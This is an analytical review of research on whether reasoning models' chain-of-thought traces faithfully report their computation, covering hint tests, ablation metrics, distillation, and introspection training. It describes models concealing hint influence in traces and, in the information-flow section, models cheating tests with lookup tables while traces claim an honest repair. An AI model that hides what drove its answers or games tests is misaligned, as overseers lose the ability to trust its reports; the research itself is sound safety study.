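In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran cue tests on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed answers in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models.

| Model | Training, as Young lists it | Admission, Claude Sonnet 4 | Admission, second method |
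|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reinforcement learning | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Reinforcement learning and SFT | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Reinforcement learning | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% | 98.9% |
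| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Reinforcement learning and SFT | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | SFT and reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 37.1% |

In Young's study, neither model size nor the training-method labels predicted admission well, although Young concludes that training method and model family predict it better than size does. The eight models listed under reinforcement learning alone average 70.3% and the four listed under both reinforcement learning and SFT average 65.4%, with a wide overlap. The labels are also rough, since R1 is listed under reinforcement learning alone even though DeepSeek also used SFT to train it. Because Young lists none of the models as distilled, the study cannot show how imitation alone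 compares with reinforcement learning.

The results depend heavily on the judge. For hints that cite an expert, the rate of admissions was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 97.3% with the second method. A search for phrases can count a trace that mentions the professor even if the trace doesn't attribute the answer to the professor. Young's hints were also more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, who reported a rate of only 39% for R1. Comparisons between models are therefore safest within a single study.

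Someone who reads only the final response could miss an influence that is explicit in the trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### Removing one step at a time

According to Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reinforcement learning is what makes models use their written steps. They tested 16 models by removing one sentence of the trace at a time and asking for the answer again. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that bring back the original answer when the model gets the question and that sentence alone. They combine the two as

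$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
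| "DeepSeek-R1-70B" | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |

The sentiment task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and the mathematics problems come from GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty classify the last three models as trained by reinforcement learning. But according to their methods section, the two DeepSeek models are R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek distilled by SFT alone. If the high necessity scores are real, they are evidence that imitation can make a model depend on its steps.

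The rest of the case for reinforcement learning is also weak. Basu and Chakraborty count xAI's Grok-4 in reasoning mode as a model without such training, but they based this label on its behaviour in the test, so its low necessity scores are not independent evidence that training made the difference. They treat GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, but Young lists it as trained by reinforcement learning, and its necessity scores are low too. Basu and Chakraborty also cite work by Han and colleagues in which rewarding correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

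The measurements also have a more basic problem. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of its trace, o4-mini matched its original answer in only 1.6% of cases. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not find an answer in many of the replies and counted them as changed answers. The paper documents one error of this kind, on a news classification task, where correcting the program lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

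The distilled models' scores could have the same problem. The paper describes no control in which the model gets its complete trace back and answers again. If 80% of answers changed even with the complete trace, a necessity score of 91% would mean that removing a sentence made little difference.

A low score is also ambiguous because more than one step in a trace can be enough to give the answer. The working student uses both steps of the pencil trace, "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31". Without the first step, it can still read 31 from the second, and without the second, it can still subtract 5 from 36. It therefore scores 0 even though it worked out the answer in the trace.

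Basu and Chakraborty argue that such redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores. They reason that with $k$ separate routes to the answer, removing a step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply 1,000 routes. But just two routes can reduce necessity to 0 if each can supply the answer alone.

### Answers that depend less on the evidence

A cue test checks for a factor that decided the answer but is missing from the trace. Conversely, a model can appear to answer from a document when it would have given the same answer if the document had said something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* that this became more common after on-policy distillation.

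In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. If the student writes "3 × 12 = 38", the teacher's next probabilities take the 38 into account and may favour a correction. The student thus gets guidance about its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's texts.

Let $p_t(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ the teacher's. For a text of $T$ tokens, the usual loss is the average reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

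$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

If the teacher gives "36" and "38" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the student gives each 0.50, that position contributes 0.830 to the sum. If the student's probabilities change to 0.90 and 0.10, the contribution falls to 0.021. Like the imitation loss, the sum compares only token probabilities.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. For each test question, they made a second version of the paper that supported a different answer. For example, if a paper reported that three people labelled each item, the edited version would change every mention of this to five. *Evidence bypass* is the share of the student's originally correct answers that stay the same after the edit.

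| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass | Relevant claims that the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| SFT on answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| SFT on teacher traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

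On-policy distillation improved the student's answers on the original papers but made it less responsive to changes in the evidence. Out of every 100 questions, the number that the student first answered correctly and then answered the same way after the evidence was edited rose from about 10 to 19. Ordinary imitation of traces had the same effect, but smaller. The pattern also appeared on a second set of questions, from peer reviews.

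The student seems to have relied more on what it had learned before this training. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained model preferred the original answer when it could not see the paper. On-policy distillation raised bypass by about 5 percentage points where this preference was weakest and by about 20 where it was strongest. When they deleted the relevant evidence, the trained student was also less likely to decline to answer. It handled reworded papers about as well as the originals, so a general difficulty with edited text does not explain the result.

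The training data made this possible because each question came with only one paper, so a student that read the answer from the paper and one that recalled it could behave identically. A direct translator and a human simulator can look alike in training for the same reason. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another student on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question, with a penalty whenever the answer a paper supported did not score higher than the other by a set margin. The new training recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept most of the gain on the originals.

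These results concern how answers change with the documents. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the student's text described how it found an answer. But after distillation, the paper supported fewer of the student's claims, so the explanations became less reliable as the student's original answers improved.

### High reliance with low admission

A hint can change an answer directly, by acting on the computation that chooses an option, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes before it takes its answer from that text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked for signs of these routes by tracking the model's confidence in the hinted option during the trace.

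In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the hinted option often rose during the trace, in much the same way whether or not the trace acknowledged the hint. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence in that option was usually high from the start and stayed there, even when the trace acknowledged the hint. The traces that acknowledged it could be accurate reports of a decision the model had already made.

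One test question asks where someone would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The sensible answer is a bookstore, but the professor hint suggests a train station. A distilled model might write that stations have newsstands, and that newsstands sell magazines, newspapers and books, so the answer must be a train station. If the model then bases its answer on this argument, the trace has influenced the answer. But the trace leaves out that the hint led the model to argue for the station.

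Such a trace omits a factor that the experimenter knows was decisive, so it is not a full report. It is not pure recitation either, if the answer depends on the text. The most natural reading is that the model combines simulation with scratchpad use. It writes the kind of argument its teacher would give for the hinted option, then uses that argument to answer. A reader who checks the steps might catch a bad argument but would not learn why the model made it.

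The difference between the two hints also fits simulation. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.42 and 0.46 for acknowledging the professor hint, but only 0.02 and 0.00 for the metadata hint. A direct translator should report both hints if both changed the answer. A model that writes what its training texts make likely could easily discuss an expert's opinion and omit a metadata tag. Alternatively, the student may represent the tag's influence in a way it cannot put into words.

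Admissions do not prove that a model is reporting its own computation, either. A student model may write "the professor chose D, so I should choose D" because R1 would write something similar. The student can then use the trace as a scratchpad, reading the sentence back and following it, which would make the statement true even if it began as imitation.

The evidence for scratchpad use in these hinted cases is still limited because the smaller distilled models answer so poorly before they write. Their low initial confidence in the hinted option may mean only that they could not yet express a choice that the hint had already settled. An experimenter could check by giving the same model a trace written with the hint, but removing the hint from the prompt. If the model still chose the train station, the trace alone would be enough to carry the hint's influence. If it returned to the bookstore,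 the hint must have been acting at least partly outside the trace.

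## Can training make a trace report the student's own computation?

More or better demonstrations can't teach a student to report its own computation, because whoever writes them never sees that computation. The training needs information about the student from another source. Researchers have tried running the student on altered prompts, restricting how information reaches its answer, and measuring its internal states. The impossibility theorem does not rule out such methods, since it does not cover training that uses information from inside the model.

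### Traces in a familiar style

Making a trace sound like the student may not bring it closer to the student's own reasoning. Wang (2026) tested such traces in *TraceForge*. Wang removed the reasoning from Qwen3.8-Max conversations, left the answers in, and trained a generator from the Qwen family to restore the reasoning. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real traces from generated ones, and Wang trained the two against each other for five rounds. By the end, a separate judge rated the generated traces about as authentic as real ones (0.68 against 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1).

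Wang then used the generator to write traces for 5,000 answers by Anthropic's Fable 5 and trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on different versions of the data. The table shows each copy's scores on two programming benchmarks.

| Training texts | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's traces and answers | 64.63% | 52.38% |
| Generated Qwen-style traces, Fable 5's answers | 68.29% | 59.52% |
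| Qwen3.8-Max's traces and answers | 46.95% | 24.60% |

Wang suspects that students learn more easily from a familiar style. The evidence is weak, because each result comes from one training run and scores varied widely during training. The student trained on Fable 5's traces scored 66.46% on HumanEval+ at one checkpoint and 33.54% at a later one. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing, since it held at all five checkpoints. But Qwen3.8-Max's real traces, which have the family style by definition, produced a much weaker student, though its answers were different too. Wang acknowledges that the comparisons don't separate style from other differences between the traces.

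Even if a familiar style does help, it doesn't make a trace a report of the student's own computation. The generator is given the question and the answer but nothing about that computation, so it writes traces conditioned on the answer in a style familiar to the student. The student already gives familiar wording a higher probability, so training has less to change. The reciting student could explain the pencil problem in Qwen's style and still leave out the 7 and the 24 that it used.

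### Training on admissions

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took their signal from the student's behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, and chose a training target according to what happened:

- If the cue left the answer unchanged, the target was the trace that the model had written without the cue.
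- If the cue changed the answer and the trace admitted it, they kept the trace.
- If the cue changed the answer and the trace didn't admit it, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the trace written *without* the cue so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the cued answer.

Llama almost never admitted the cue's influence unprompted, so Claude wrote nearly all the admissions. In one example, the original trace concludes that a state law is unconstitutional. The edited version says that an earlier response pointed to option B and that this is now influencing the analysis, then argues for B. The experiment on the student determined whether the target contained an admission, but Claude decided where the cue entered the argument and how it affected the reasoning. The target is therefore accurate about whether the cue mattered, but its account of how the cue mattered is largely invented.

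Turpin and colleagues used two kinds of cue for this fine-tuning and kept five others for testing. They then applied reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that paid the model for following all seven. If $c$ is the share of answers that the cue influences and $a$ is the share of those whose traces admit it, the rate of undetected influence is

$$(1-a)\,c$$

The table shows averages for the five cues that the fine-tuning had left out.

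| Fine-tuning before reinforcement | Admission before | Admission after | Undetected influence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training on admissions | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time, but they differed in what they wrote. Admissions rose from 43% to 94% during reinforcement learning, even though they were not directly rewarded. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already writes about cues can more easily exploit them in writing. If the model writes that a hint points to C and then answers C, it gets the reward, and training reinforces the whole text. The admission may therefore have become a useful step in the scratchpad, but it also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, most admissions named both the cued answer and the one the evidence favoured,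 while afterwards most only mentioned a hint.

### Has the student learned to report, or only how an admission sounds?

A student that has learned only the form of an admission should also admit influence when the cue had no effect. Turpin and colleagues checked this and found that, before reinforcement, the student correctly made no admission in 97% of cases where an unfamiliar cue was present but did not influence the answer. They averaged this 97% with the admission rate to get a *balanced accuracy*, which is 50% for a model whose admissions are unrelated to actual influence. The student scored 68%, so it wasn't just reacting to the presence of a cue.

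Reinforcement first raised balanced accuracy to 77%, then lowered it to 57% as the model came to admit influence almost every time. If it was admitting about 94% of real influences by then, a balanced accuracy of 57% means it also claimed influence in roughly 80% of the cases where there was none. Such cases had become rare because the model was following nearly every cue, so a model that always admitted influence would almost always be right. The high admission rate is therefore poor evidence that the model was reporting its own computation.

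Even the 68% could have come from good guessing. Cues probably sway a model more on hard questions, so a student could learn to report influence whenever a question looks hard. To test this, one could train a different model on the same texts and have it predict which of the student's answers the cue had changed. If it did as well as the student, the student's accuracy would not be evidence of access to its own computation, since the question would have provided enough information. A more direct test would cancel the cue's effect inside the student while leaving the prompt unchanged. A student that reports its own computation should then stop reporting the influence.

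Success with planted hints may also fail to carry over to ordinary prompts. Hase and Potts (2026) developed a related method that rewards traces for helping another model predict the student's behaviour on altered prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 in a more general setting based on benchmark questions.

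### Sending the answer through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use no sample admissions at all. They want the prompt $P$ to influence the answer $A$ through the trace $C$, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. They ask for three properties:

- The trace is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
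- It is *complete* if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the trace is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer.

The model writes its attempts and receives its scores as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues change only the next stage, in which the algorithm adjusts the parameters. They tried four ways of weakening the shortcut there:

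- The *update mask* stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the algorithm recalculates their probabilities.
- The *gradient mask* leaves that calculation alone but prevents training from strengthening the attention from answer to prompt.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the parameter changes.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the prompt becomes a less dependable source.

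To test CoT Gradient on unfamiliar hints, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, using either this method or ordinary reinforcement learning. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary reinforcement learning, traces for answers that followed the hint mentioned it less and less often as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit mentions held steady, and the rate by a looser measure settled at around 90%.

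The looser measure is weaker evidence than the steady rate of explicit mentions. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, it counts any trace that contains the hinted number, and a trace that ends in that number will usually contain it even if it doesn't mention the hint. Only CoT Gradient went through this test, partly because the two masks need too much computation for a model of this size.

The arithmetic experiments show more directly what the training changes. Each problem came with a professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. Jia and colleagues altered the guess either in the prompt or where the trace repeated it, and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary reinforcement, the copy in the prompt increasingly dominated. With CoT Gradient and both masks, the models came to rely on the copy in the trace about as much as the one in the prompt, or more.

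That is scratchpad use, and it can occur without any reporting. Jia and colleagues also trained Gemma models to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs in a lookup table. Ordinary reinforcement produced traces that almost never revealed the table, whereas CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask made it appear in the traces much more often. But in one published example, the trace describes misread dimensions and wrong ranges, then presents the lookup table as a corrected version. A reader can catch the cheating because the model drafted its code in the trace, even though the words around the code describe an honest repair.

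A trace can have all three properties and still omit what led the model to its answer. The model that answers "train station" because of a professor's hint writes that stations have newsstands and never mentions the professor. Its trace can be sufficient, because the argument points to one option; complete, because the hint adds nothing once the argument is written; and necessary, because a different argument would produce a different answer. All three properties concern the step from trace to answer, but the hint influenced the model earlier, when it chose what to write. Blocking the shortcut may encourage a model to copy the hint into its trace, but an argument built to fit the hint would work just as well.

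These measures of faithfulness need more testing. To check them, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where it switched its answer, with the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which did so in 54.3%. The measures based on entropy and gradients ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but another measure ranked it as less faithful. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

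### Explanations checked by experiment

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, let experiments on the model supply the training labels. One kind of question concerns activation patching. Given "Paris is the capital of", would the model's answer change if part of its internal state came from "Rome is the capital of" instead? They run the experiment, put the result into a standard sentence, and train a model to produce that sentence. If $T(M,q)$ is the result for model $M$ and question $q$, the loss is

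$$-\mathbb{E}_q \log p_\theta\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)$$

This is still an imitation loss, but its labels now contain information about the model's internals. A second kind of question is about how the model's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt, and a third is about what kind of text activates a given internal feature.

Li and colleagues trained two models to explain Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what it would be.

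| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | After patching | After removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen3-8B explained itself better than Llama explained it. Li and colleagues take this advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this hypothesis as the main reason to train models to explain themselves rather than train separate models to read their internal states.

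The advantage may come more from representing things in much the same way as the model being explained than from being that same model. When the task was to describe internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 49.7 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6, but its score rose to 33.8 when it started with a ready-made conversion between its internal states and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

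The hint results have another possible explanation. When asked what it would have answered without the hint, Qwen3-8B could work out the question again and compare the two answers. Llama would do worse because it gives different answers. Such a prediction would be accurate and useful to a developer, but it would not describe the steps that led to the original answer.

Karvonen and colleagues applied similar training to a broader set of behaviours. Their automated investigator looks for odd responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour, and the skill carried over to new sources of prompts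 and to planted hints. They do not claim that the models use privileged access to make these predictions.

### Explanations that bypass the computation

A correct explanation can also come from memory. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. Common sense could not have supplied these weights, yet the models' reports of them correlated with the real values at about 0.5. But each model may have stored a fact about its preferences during fine-tuning and recalled it later, without monitoring how it made any particular decision.

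*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies this kind of failure using simple internal signals, which make it easy to check what a report depends on. Ordinary SFT on self-reports led to *causal bypass*, in which the report does not causally depend on the signal it is supposed to describe. Intervening on the model's internal states during training corrected this, and the improvement extended to other token positions. When the experimenter controls the signal, a report that ignores it will often be wrong, so the loss is lower for a direct translator than for a simulator.

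Labels can also go out of date as training changes the model. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the copy was describing itself as it was before training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its answers. Some answers changed anyway. In those cases, the explanations matched the new behaviour, which no label described, rather than the old behaviour 79% of the time for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

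This is the best evidence here that training on explanations can do more than teach a student to repeat them. Guo and colleagues also patched internal states at many positions and compared the effects on the model's answer with those on its explanation. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.527 without it, which suggests that the penalty led the answer and explanation to share more computation. Some sharing is inevitable because the model reads the same question in both cases.

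All of these experiments train models to answer questions about their own behaviour or internal states, which is a narrower task than writing a trace. Karvonen and colleagues switched off their models' reasoning in the main experiments. Their results were weaker and mixed when they trained models to write open-ended explanations instead of yes-or-no predictions.

To extend the approach to traces, developers would have to identify the intermediate steps that the student computes internally for each solution. If patching confirmed that the reciting student used the 7 and the 24, the training target could become "12 − 5 = 7; 7 + 24 = 31", and the loss would then favour an accurate report. But Dalton's attempts to isolate a single carry in addition show how difficult that measurement is. Training on this target could also change the computation it describes, because a student that learns to write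 7 may begin to read it back, and its answer would then depend on the written 7 instead of the one it had computed internally.
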